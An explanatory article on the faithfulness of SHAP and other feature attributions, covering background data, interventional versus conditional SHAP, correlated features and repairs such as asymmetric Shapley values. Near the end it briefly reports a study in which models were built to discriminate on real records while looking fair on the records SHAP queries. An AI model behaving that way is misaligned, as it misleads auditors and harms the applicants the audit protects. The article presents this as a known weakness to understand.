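# Can SHAP and other feature attributions be trusted to show what a model uses?

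## Feature attributions and what it means for one to be faithful

A feature attribution gives each input to a machine-learning model a score meant to show how much that input contributed to a prediction. The inputs, called *features*, might be an applicant's income, a pixel in a scan or a word in a film review. Most attribution methods are *post-hoc*, meaning that an analyst runs them after training and they are not part of how the model reaches its predictions. Linear models don't really need such a method, because each feature has a single coefficient that shows what it does. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) that tree ensembles and neural networks perform so many operations that nobody can work out a feature's role by looking at the parameters.

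The best-known attribution method is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it on a formula that game theorists use to divide a joint profit among the people who earned it. Whether a SHAP chart shows why the model made its decision depends partly on how the analyst set up the calculation and partly on which of several things we mean by "the model uses this feature."

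### One loan decision

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, trained a model on records from the lender Lending Club to predict whether a borrower will default. The model takes five features and adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its output for one applicant with a high income was 0.28, which meant rejection under a cut-off that accepts 15% of applications. The average output over all applicants was 0.14, so the attribution scores had to account for a difference of 0.14. Merrick and Taly then repeated the calculation, comparing the applicant with those the model accepted.

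| Comparison group | Average output | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

(Each row adds up to 0.27 instead of 0.28 because of rounding.) The model, the applicant and the prediction are the same in both rows. Someone who saw only the first row could conclude that credit score, income and debt had no part in the rejection, and Merrick and Taly warn against that reading. Both rows are correct, but the first explains why the prediction is 0.28 rather than the average, and the second explains why it is 0.28 rather than what successful applicants get.

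*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes the comparison group explicit by comparing each declined applicant with 50 records (30 in one dataset) from applicants who passed by a small margin. The group of characteristics with the highest average score becomes the leading candidate for the reason the lender gives.

The comparison is there because of a practical obstacle. To measure what a feature contributes, one has to know what the model would output without it, and most trained models cannot run with an input left blank. So the analyst supplies a *value function*, a rule $v(S)$ that gives the model's output when one knows only the features in the set $S$. The usual rule keeps the applicant's own values for the features in $S$, fills in the rest from other records, and averages the model's outputs over those records. The records are the *background data*,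 and a single record in that role is a *baseline*. For the rejected applicant in the first row, $v$ of the empty set is 0.14 and $v$ of all five features is 0.28. (Whether the fill-in values should ignore the known features, as in interventional SHAP, or be likely given them, as in conditional SHAP, is a further choice that can change the scores.)

### The Shapley formula

Chen and colleagues introduce the formula with a company. The day's profit depends on which employees come to work, $v(S)$ is the profit when the group $S$ turns up, and the problem is how to pay each person for their part in the total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed an answer in the early 1950s. Replace employees with features and profit with the model's output, and the score of feature $i$ among $d$ features is

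$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $D$ is the set of all features. The bracket is the *marginal contribution* of $i$ to $S$: how far the output moves when $i$ joins the features in $S$.

The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ arrive before $i$ when all the features arrive one at a time in a random order. The features in $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ orders and those after $i$ in $(d-|S|-1)!$ orders, out of $d!$ orders altogether. The five loan features have 120 orders. In four of them, address and income come before recently opened accounts and the other two features come after, so that set has weight 1/30. The empty set has weight 24/120, or 1/5. The weights for sets of each size add up to the same total, here 1/5. A feature's effect when it arrives first therefore counts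 as much as its effect when it arrives last, and the score is an average of contributions that may be very different.

Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. In model terms, and close to the form in which *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) states them, they are:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, the prediction minus the average prediction on the background data. Writers on attribution also call this completeness. It is why a SHAP plot can start at an average and arrive at the prediction. In a credit example from *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an interview study about legal requirements for explanations, the features together push a "good credit" score from an average of 0.7 down to 0.32.
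- **Symmetry.** If two features make the same marginal contribution to every set that contains neither of them, they get the same score.
- **Dummy player.** A feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Additivity.** If a model is the sum of two models, a feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two.

Efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom are statements about $v$, which the analyst chose, and only indirectly about the model.

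### A model that needs both features and a model that needs either

The smallest interesting case has two yes/no features, an input where both are 1, and the baseline (0,0). Let the first model be AND: it outputs 1 only if both features are 1. Then

$$v(\emptyset)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=0,\quad v(\{2\})=0,\quad v(\{1,2\})=1.$$

The two features can be added in two orders. If feature 1 is added first, it contributes 0 and feature 2 then contributes 1. In the other order, feature 2 contributes 0 and feature 1 contributes 1. Averaging over the orders gives $\phi_1 = \tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 = \tfrac12$, and the same for feature 2.

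Now let the model be OR, which outputs 1 if at least one feature is 1. Only $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ change, and both are now 1. The feature added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so the scores are again 1/2 and 1/2.

At this input, setting feature 1 back to 0 lowers the AND model's output to 0 but leaves the OR model's output at 1. For example, a feature value of 1 could mean a defect in a loan application, and an output of 1 could mean rejection. Applicants rejected by the two models would receive identical SHAP charts, even though the AND model would approve the loan if either defect were repaired and the OR model would require both repairs.

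A better estimator would not fix this, because the scores are already exact. Suppose a model has $v(\emptyset)=0$, $v(\{1,2\})=1$ and the same value $c$ for each feature alone. Each score is then $\tfrac12 c + \tfrac12(1-c) = \tfrac12$, as efficiency and symmetry alone require. The scores don't depend on $c$, which is the number that distinguishes AND from OR. More generally, a value function on $d$ features has $2^d$ entries, while the attribution has only $d$ scores and a starting value, so the loan model's 32 numbers are reduced to six.

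Averaging over background data can also hide large effects when some are positive and others negative. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals for a particular hour. The hour of the day got an average score of only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature. But in over 60% of the comparisons with individual background records, the hour of the day had the largest score of any feature. Its scores were positive against some records and negative against others, so they largely cancelled out in the average.

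### How the scores come about, and what other methods compute

Calculating the scores exactly from the formula requires $v$ for every set of features, which means about a thousand sets for ten features and over a billion for thirty. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth for every model. Practical tools therefore either estimate the scores or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

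KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature sets, so its scores have sampling error. It relies on Lundberg and Lee's result that the Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted linear regression. KernelSHAP draws sets of features, evaluates $v$ on each, and fits a linear function with one coefficient per feature, where the coefficient applies if the feature is in the set. The fitted coefficients are the scores. A set of size $s$ gets the weight $(d-1)/\bigl[\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)\bigr]$, so with five features a set of one or four counts three times as much as a set of two or three. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up to the right total. The procedure uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on anything that turns inputs into a number.

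TreeSHAP gives exact scores for decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced it as a single recursive pass down each tree. At a split on income, feature sets that include income follow the branch matching the applicant's income, while sets that lack it contribute to both branches. For each set size, the algorithm tracks the proportion of sets that reach each leaf, because the Shapley weights depend on size. This reduces the computation time from exponential to polynomial. When a model sums many trees, TreeSHAP can score each tree separately and add the results, because Shapley values are additive.

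LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is slightly older than SHAP and works differently. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) generate variants of an input by switching parts of it off, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. They run the model on each variant, then fit a linear model limited to a handful of the parts, giving more weight to variants closer to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and they apply only near that input. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if the model being explained is strongly non-linear even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

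A plain gradient measures only the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the given input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how this can mislead, using a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only input and the output is 1 higher than at the baseline $x=0$.

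Integrated Gradients, their remedy, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the flat-topped example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the entire change. Integrated Gradients scores satisfy completeness, as Shapley values do, but the two methods can disagree. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, which sets the minimum. Shapley values split the output equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, because the four values of $v$ are the same as for AND. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", and no fact about the function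 seems to decide between them.

### Faithful and plausible

If several lists of scores can each be correct by their own definition, judging between them requires a standard outside those definitions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two such standards. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces people. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses two extreme examples to show that an explanation can meet one standard without the other. A printout of all the model's weights is perfectly faithful but convinces nobody. If one instead asked users which features they would go by and gave them their own answers as the explanation, it would be as plausible as possible but have no connection with the model.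 So when an attribution looks strange, such as one that ranks "the" and "a" as the top words in a film review, either the model really relies on those words or the method has misreported what it uses.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the model's reasoning. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't establish that it is faithful. A system could highlight random nouns and verbs whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement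 of an explanation's quality.

They list the original SHAP paper among those that mix up the two standards. In that paper, Lundberg and Lee tested SHAP against human intuition. They taught people recruited online a simple "sickness score", which is 5 if a patient has only fever or only cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. Asked to divide the score of a patient with both symptoms, participants agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. The participants knew the whole model, so they were not guessing at how it worked. Since each symptom alone gives 5 and the pair gives 2, SHAP assigns each symptom $\tfrac12\cdot 5 + \tfrac12\cdot(2-5) = 1$. Fever therefore has an attribution of +1, yet if the fever went away, this patient's sickness score would rise from 2 to 5. Participants found +1 and +1 a sensible way to divide the credit, but a reader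 could still wrongly take the chart to mean that fever is making this patient's score worse.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging a method's faithfulness by degree, for a particular kind of model, task and region of inputs. Any explanation that is simpler than the model approximates it and so loses information, and there will always be inputs where the explanation doesn't match the model. They think that papers which declare a method unfaithful because of one counterexample have become unproductive.

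### Four meanings of "the model uses this feature"

Even a graded standard needs something to be faithful *to*. In ordinary speech "the model uses income" can mean at least four things.

1. **The function depends on income somewhere.** There is at least one pair of inputs that differ only in income and get different outputs. This is a property of the model as a whole and may be irrelevant to the applicant at hand. Sundararajan and colleagues build one of their axioms on it: if the function does not depend mathematically on a variable, the variable's score must be zero.
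2. **The output changes if one nudges income here.** Everything else about this applicant stays fixed. Gradients measure this for very small changes. At the input (1,1), both features of the AND model pass the test and both features of the OR model fail it.
3. **Income moves the output away from a reference case.** SHAP and Integrated Gradients address this one, and it has no answer until someone names the reference. The rejected applicant's income scored 0.00 against all applicants and 0.02 against the accepted ones.
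4. **Income figures in the internal computation.** Picture two programs that compute OR. One reads feature 1 and, if it finds a 1, stops without looking at feature 2. The other starts with feature 2. At (1,1) they have read different features, and their outputs agree on every possible input.

SHAP gives those two programs the same scores by design. Its scores depend only on the mapping from inputs to outputs, a property that *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) and others call implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues require this property of any attribution method because training can produce the same function with different parameters, and the explanation should not depend on which parameters it happened to produce. Lyu and colleagues object that models with identical outputs may still reason differently. Sorting algorithms,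 for example, all return the same sorted list but need different descriptions because they reach it by different steps. Both positions seem right, but for different purposes. A rejected applicant has little reason to care which feature the program read first, but a researcher who wants to know how a network arrives at its answers needs that kind of detail, and SHAP scores on the inputs don't provide it.

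Finding a feature inside a network also does not show that the model uses it. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded the tense and number of words even though these had no bearing on the task's labels, so information can be present without affecting the prediction. Patterns in the training data do not show what a model uses either. Income may predict default very well among real borrowers while a particular model ignores it. None of the four meanings covers this relationship between income and default among borrowers.

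For people affected by a model's decision, the most important distinction is between what moved the output away from a reference and what would change it from its current value. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes an assistant for credit applicants that uses a separate chart for each. It shows a SHAP-style chart for questions such as why a score is low, and another plot to show how the predicted score would change if one factor varied and all the others kept their original values. For the OR model, the first chart would show two equal bars and the second would show a flat line.

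### The case for SHAP

SHAP brought order to a field that, in 2017, had several methods with separate justifications and no principled way to choose between them. Lundberg and Lee noticed that six of these methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus a score for each feature that is present. They then required three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the starting value and the scores add up to the model's output. *Missingness* means that an absent feature gets a score of zero. *Consistency* means that if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same, whichever other features are present, the feature's score does not fall. Only one method of this form has all three properties, and the scores it gives are Shapley values.

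Consistency is perhaps the most attractive of these. Without it, income's score could fall after a developer changed a model to rely more on income. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME sets its weights by rules of thumb, which do not guarantee consistency or local accuracy. KernelSHAP keeps LIME's regression but changes the weights so that both properties hold. It also needed fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods to reach a similar accuracy. Because it needs only the model's outputs, the same procedure, with the same guarantees, works for a tree ensemble, a neural network or a vendor's system that the user can only query.

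Shapley values are therefore the only option for someone who wants an additive list of scores with the three properties and has fixed a value function. The AND and OR models show the drawback of the additive form. The value function is the weaker point, because the theorem takes it as given. Someone has to define a cooperative game for the model, as Chen and colleagues stress, and different definitions lead to different scores that all satisfy the axioms. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) is named for this multiplicity. Sarpong and Commey (2026) go further in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, arguing that every attribution method depends on such assumptions. The choice is already visible in the 2017 paper, where Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function and then estimated it as if the features were independent.

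## How background data and correlated features change the scores

Even in a model with only two features, changing the background data or switching between interventional and conditional SHAP can alter a score's size, rank or sign, although the model stays the same.

### One model, two backgrounds

Let the model be $f = 3a + 2b$ and the input $a = 1$, $b = 1$, so that the output is 5. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derive the scores for any linear model. When feature $i$ joins a set, its term changes from the coefficient times the background average to the coefficient times the actual value, and no other term moves. The marginal contribution is therefore the same for every set, and the score is

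$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the coefficient and $\bar{x}_i$ the feature's average in the background data.

If both features average 0 in the background, the scores are 3 and 2. If $a$ averages 2 and $b$ averages 0, the scores are $3(1-2) = -3$ and 2. In both cases, the average output over the background plus the scores equals the model's output, since $0 + 3 + 2 = 5$ and $6 - 3 + 2 = 5$. Raising $a$ by 1 adds 3 to the output under either background, so the minus sign only means that this input has less of $a$ than the background average. A feature's score changes sign whenever the input's value lies between the two background averages. In a linear credit model where higher income raises the output, an applicant earning \$50,000 gets a positive income score against a background averaging \$40,000 and a negative one against a background averaging \$70,000.

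In *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021) use a model that adds up four inputs, here 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a single all-zero record as background, SHAP returns 1, 2, 3 and 4. With 100 records whose values they drew uniformly between 0 and 10, the average output is 20.36 and the scores are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. This reverses the order of importance, measured by the absolute size of the scores. Geada and colleagues say that the second list reflects the workings of the model poorly. That is a little harsh, because the scores correctly give each input's distance from its background average. But someone who wanted to know what the model does would understandably prefer the first list, and Geada and colleagues point out that choosing zeros required already knowing the model.

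Values drawn uniformly between 0 and 10 average 5, so an unlimited background would give scores of exactly −4, −3, −2 and −1. The reported scores differ slightly because the background was a random sample of 100 records. A larger sample would tend to shrink those differences, but it would not reduce the change from +1 to about −4, which comes from choosing a different background for comparison.

Analysts sometimes choose an unusual background on purpose. Geada and colleagues explained a model of Californian house prices using first a random sample of the training data as the background, then 100 cluster centres that summarise the data, and then all 16,512 training records. All three gave very similar scores. When they instead used constructed records for which the model predicts the lowest price in the training data, nearly every score became positive, because almost any feature raises the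 prediction above that price. They suggest the same approach for loan applicants, who could see how they compare with a perfect candidate. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) uses a background of records that closely resemble the anomaly being explained. By the linear formula, a feature with the same value in the anomaly and the similar records scores zero, so only features that differ receive credit.

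As with the fever example, scores can't be read as advice on what to change, even when the comparison is well chosen. Kumar and colleagues show this with a one-feature model, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1 in the population. The average output is 0, so a person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2 and a score of +2. But the output is highest at $x = 1$, so any change in $x$ would lower it.

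One also can't rely on a faithfulness test to choose the background. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that predict the behaviour of physical systems, tested two baselines, zeros and each sample's own average, on two problems. The choice made no meaningful difference to measured faithfulness, although the paper warns that maps from different baselines can be uncorrelated. A clearer reason to choose between them is that zero is not a physically valid value for some quantities, such as density.

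Sarpong and Commey report an even larger effect for Integrated Gradients, where switching from a zero baseline to a mean baseline can reverse the signs of most features' scores for the same model and input. They count this as a fault only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the one correct attribution. That seems right, because a SHAP score is also measured relative to background data and can't be interpreted without knowing what that data was.

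### How many background records are enough

Most analysts use only a sample of their chosen comparison population, because each extra record requires more runs of the model. The SHAP documentation suggests 100 records. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested that advice in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, using a neural network that predicts death in hospital from intensive-care records. They drew 100 background samples of each size between 100 and 1,000 records, then ranked the variables by their total absolute scores over 13,476 patients.

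Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters and measured how far the same quarter contained the same variables in two rankings. This score averaged 0.868 with 100 background records and 0.924 with 1,000, where 1 is perfect agreement. A stricter measure, based on whether neighbouring variables appear in the same order, rose from 0.432 to 0.644. In a quarter with three variables, swapping the last two reduces the stricter score to zero. The broad grouping of variables was therefore fairly steady, but their exact order was not, even with 1,000 records and an average over thousands of patients. Variables near the top and bottom moved less than those in the middle. The study used one dataset and one model, so the particular numbers may not apply to others.

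Scores for an individual can be less stable because they aren't averaged over many people. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant whom a model rejects with high confidence. One run of SHAP gives credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. Another run on the same model and applicant gives savings, checking account and credit history.

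Hwang and colleagues tested several kinds of model on four datasets, using five different draws of 100 background records. Explanations often disagreed substantially, even for high-confidence predictions. Redrawing the background mattered most on the larger datasets, while on the smaller ones retraining the model usually changed the explanations more. The researchers caution that the background may not cause all the variation between runs, because KernelSHAP can also sample feature sets. This applies particularly to the loan dataset, whose 16 features form 65,536 possible sets, of which KernelSHAP evaluated at most 1,024. The other three datasets have eight or ten features, so KernelSHAP could evaluate every set within the same limit, and the background is the most likely cause of the variation.

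Replacing the random sample with cluster centres made reruns more alike, but the scores could then differ sharply from those computed with the full training data. Stable scores can still be wrong. Suppose $f = a^2$ and the background has two records, $a = 0$ and $a = 2$. The average output is 2, but the output at their centre, $a = 1$, is 1. Every rerun with the centre therefore starts from 1 instead of 2 and is off by the same amount. Hwang and colleagues say that the background is part of the quantity being estimated, so summarising the data may change that quantity.

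Larger background samples help but take longer to run. In one configuration, Yuan and colleagues used 100 background records to explain predictions for 9,000 people, which took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. They note that the running time grows in proportion to the number of background records, so 1,000 records would take around ten days.

### Credit for a feature the model never reads

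So far the fill-in values have not depended on the known features. Now suppose the model is $f = a$, which does not use $b$, but $a$ and $b$ are correlated in the data. They follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The input is again (1,1).

When $a$ is absent, interventional SHAP draws its value from the background data regardless of $b$, so knowing $b$ leaves the expected output at 0. Conditional SHAP instead draws values of $a$ that are likely when $b = 1$, and these average 0.8.

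| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $v(\emptyset)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $v(\{a\})$ | 1 | 1 |
| $v(\{b\})$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| $v(\{a,b\})$ | 1 | 1 |
| Score of $a$ | 1 | $\tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12(1-0.8) = 0.6$ |
| Score of $b$ | 0 | $\tfrac12\cdot 0.8 + \tfrac12\cdot 0 = 0.4$ |

Conditional SHAP thus gives 40% of the credit to a feature that the model does not use. This violates Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's requirement that a variable get zero credit if the function does not depend on it. The dummy axiom still holds, because $b$ contributes 0.8 in the conditional game when it is added first.

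The result can look even stranger at other inputs, such as (0,1), where the model outputs 0, which is also its average output. Interventional SHAP gives both features a score of zero. Conditional SHAP gives $b$ a score of 0.4 and $a$ a score of −0.4, because learning that $b = 1$ raises the expected output to 0.8 and learning that $a = 0$ then brings it back to 0. These scores correctly describe how an observer would update a forecast of the model's output on learning the features one at a time.

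Which version a user gets depends on the software and its settings. KernelSHAP uses the interventional calculation. Kumar and colleagues class the original TreeSHAP as conditional, with an exception for features on which the tree never splits. TreeSHAP estimates conditional averages from the training records that reached each leaf, and the tree holds no information about those features. For a tree that splits only on $a$, TreeSHAP would therefore give $b$ a score of zero rather than the 0.4 that the conditional definition requires.

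There are also more than two ways to fill in a missing value. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ones that are practical for fast decisions, such as fraud checks.

| Rule | Source of the absent values | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | One reference record | Scores are very sensitive to the record |
| Uniform | Any values within a set range | Ignores how the data are distributed |
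| Marginal (interventional) | Background records, taken together | Breaks links with the known features |
| Joint-marginal | Each feature's own distribution, separately | Breaks all links between features |
| Conditional | Values likely given the known features | Hard to estimate with many features |
| Filtered conditional | Background records with particular model outputs | Mixes attribution with a contrast |
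| Search counterfactual | Constructed records with a chosen output | Unstable and slow to compute |

In a comparison of eight versions on five datasets, counting zeros and averages as separate fixed baselines, no version did best on every measure. Versions whose scores changed little when the input changed slightly did better on the deletion test, which removes features in order of importance, and they spread the credit over more features. The zero baseline did best on the deletion test, but its scores did not agree with those from the versions that draw on real records.

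### Two models that agree on every real case

Now let $a$ and $b$ be identical in the data, perhaps because a database stores the same income under two column names. The models $f = a$ and $g = b$ then give the same output for every real person. At (1,1), with a background average of 0, interventional SHAP gives $a$ and $b$ the scores (1,0) for $f$ and (0,1) for $g$.

The difference comes entirely from inputs that never occur. To evaluate the set containing only $a$, interventional SHAP keeps $a = 1$ and takes $b$ from a background record, say −0.5. The mixed input (1, −0.5) breaks the rule that the columns are equal. Model $f$ outputs 1 there and model $g$ outputs −0.5, although the two models agree on every real record. Conditional SHAP uses only inputs that can occur and gives both models the scores (0.5, 0.5).

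Any model of the form $ka + (1-k)b$ has the same outputs on real data as these two models, and its interventional scores at (1,1) are $k$ and $1-k$. With $k = 5$, the scores are 5 and −4. All values of $k$ fit the training data equally well, so the value a model ends up with depends on details of the training procedure and may change with retraining.

Kumar and colleagues give a less artificial example in which an analyst has added the product of two measurements as a third column, $x_3 = x_1 x_2$. When interventional SHAP keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ but draws $x_3$ from another record, $x_3$ will almost certainly not equal $x_1 x_2$, and nothing in training determined what the model should output for such a record. They also describe how Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on real records but not on the mixed records that KernelSHAP uses.

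### The case for each version

Supporters of interventional SHAP treat the model as a function of its inputs. Kumar and colleagues report that Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical for a feature the model doesn't use to receive credit. Janzing and colleagues (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat attribution as a causal problem, in which removing a feature means intervening on the model's input. An analyst can feed any value to a program, regardless of how the features are correlated in the real world. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, add that this approach has the advantage of requiring no assumptions about the distribution of the data, citing Janzing and colleagues and Sundararajan and Najmi's *The many Shapley values for model explanation*.

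Supporters of the conditional version start from the cases people will use the model on. Aas and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, and Frye and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, fill in absent features with values that fit the known ones. On this view, the model's outputs for a 35-year-old pensioner with a newborn's body weight are arbitrary results of extrapolation, and an explanation of a real decision should not depend on them.

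Suppose someone wants to know whether changing $b$ alone would alter the output of $f = a$ when the features are correlated. It would not, and only interventional SHAP gives $b$ a score of zero. Now suppose a regulator suspects that a lender's model uses a substitute for a protected characteristic, such as postcode for race. Interventional SHAP gives any characteristic that isn't an input a score of zero, however much the postcode reveals about it. Conditional SHAP can give it a nonzero score, which Kumar and colleagues relate to work by Adler and colleagues (2018) on auditing models for indirect influence.

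The two camps disagree more sharply about the duplicate columns. Someone comparing how $f$ and $g$ treat the people in the data should want identical explanations, because the models treat those people identically. But inputs that are impossible now can occur later. If a software fault stops the second income column from updating, $f$ will carry on as before, but $g$ will start to make bad decisions. Interventional SHAP shows the difference between the models before the fault occurs, when an engineer responsible for the system would need to know about it.

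In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) recommend choosing between interventional and conditional SHAP by purpose, and the examples support this. Interventional SHAP is better suited to the narrower question of what the model computes, since it never credits a variable that the function ignores. A large interventional score may not matter for real cases, though, because it may come from impossible ones. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey similarly recommend interventional TreeSHAP as the default, plus a discussion of conditional scores where the correlation is a meaningful part of the data's structure, such as when one column is a function of another.

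### Why choosing by purpose is not enough

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP a catch-22. There can be good reasons to pick either, but interventional SHAP queries the model on impossible records, and conditional SHAP requires working out what is likely given each set of features. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ sets, each with its own distribution. Sarpong and Commey describe how Aas and colleagues approximate these distributions with standard statistical families, while Frye and colleagues train a generative model to produce plausible values. With either method, the explanation depends on a second model that might be wrong.

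In the example with $f = a$, the score of $b$ at (1,1) is half the estimated correlation. An analyst who estimates 0.6 instead of 0.8 will report 0.3 instead of 0.4, even though the analyst knows the model's output everywhere. The most direct estimate averages the model's output over records that match the known values. This fails when each of an applicant's $d$ feature values is unique in the data, because any one of them singles out that applicant. Every non-empty set of features then has the same value, and each feature gets exactly $1/d$ of the total, whatever the model does with it.

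Kumar and colleagues also show that conditional scores depend on which columns the analyst chooses to score. For example, suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent with mean 0, the model is $f = AB$, and the input is (1,1). Knowing one feature leaves the expected output at 0 and knowing both raises it to 1, so each gets 1/2. If we add a column $C$ that always equals $B$, the three features can be revealed in six orders. In four of them, $B$ or $C$ comes before $A$, and adding $A$ raises the expected output from 0 to 1. $A$ therefore gets 2/3, while $B$ and $C$ get 1/6 each. The model's output is the same for every real record, but the total credit for the information in $B$ has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. If $B$ were a protected characteristic and $C$ a seemingly neutral column that matched it, an audit that scored both columns would report a different amount of influence from an audit that scored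 only one.

In the same paper, Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values handle products poorly even when the features are independent, so that the dispute about fill-in values doesn't arise. If a model multiplies $d$ independent features that all have mean 0, leaving out any feature makes the expected output 0. Every feature then gets $1/d$ of the output, including one whose value is a hundred times larger than the rest. They conclude that the Shapley framework is ill-suited as a general solution to measuring feature importance. Their counterexamples support that conclusion, but they matter less for a nearly additive model with independent features, where the linear formula gives each score a clear meaning.

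### Repairs and what they cost

One way to handle duplicates is to score them as a group. If $B$ and $C$ count as one player in the last example, $A$ and the pair each get 1/2 again. If the duplicate columns $a$ and $b$ form a group, the pair gets the whole score for both $f$ and $g$, and SHAP no longer needs impossible inputs because it always fills in the two columns together. However, an engineer can't tell from the group's score which column the model uses. It is also unclear where a group should end. Identical columns clearly belong together, but there is no clear rule for columns with a correlation of 0.8, and a chain of moderately related features could put most of the table into one group. Sarpong and Commey add that scores for different groupings are not comparable unless the analyst states how the features were grouped.

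A more ambitious repair uses knowledge of which features cause which. Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019) proposed *asymmetric Shapley values*, which give up the symmetry axiom and average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the earlier example, where $f = a$ and the correlation is 0.8, if $a$ causes $b$, the only permitted order is $a$ then $b$, so $a$ scores 1 and $b$ scores 0. If $b$ causes $a$, $a$ scores 0.2 and $b$ scores 0.8. The ordinary conditional scores, 0.6 for $a$ and 0.4 for $b$, are the average of the two. The causal assumption can therefore move most of the credit from one feature to the other, and examining the model cannot confirm that assumption. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation.

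They also say that once the analyst marks $C$ as an effect of $B$, the copy gets zero and the other scores return to what they were without it. That is true for additive models. For the product $AB$, however, three of the six orders put $B$ before $C$, and weighting them equally gives scores of 2/3 for $A$, 1/3 for $B$ and 0 for $C$, so $A$ still scores higher than it would without the copy.

RelShap, the method of Lee and colleagues, is narrower. It rules out impossible combinations of feature values, using rules from the database that produced the training table, but doesn't estimate which combinations are likely. In their running example, a lender's table contains both an applicant's age and a life stage that age fully determines. Ordinary SHAP explains the rejection of a 35-year-old partly by combining age 35 with the life stage "older", taken from a 63-year-old's record. Life stage comes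 out as the top feature, with a score of 0.23. RelShap allows age 35 to be combined only with "middle". Life stage then scores zero, and age becomes the top feature. Lee and colleagues calculated both sets of scores exactly, so sampling error cannot explain the change.

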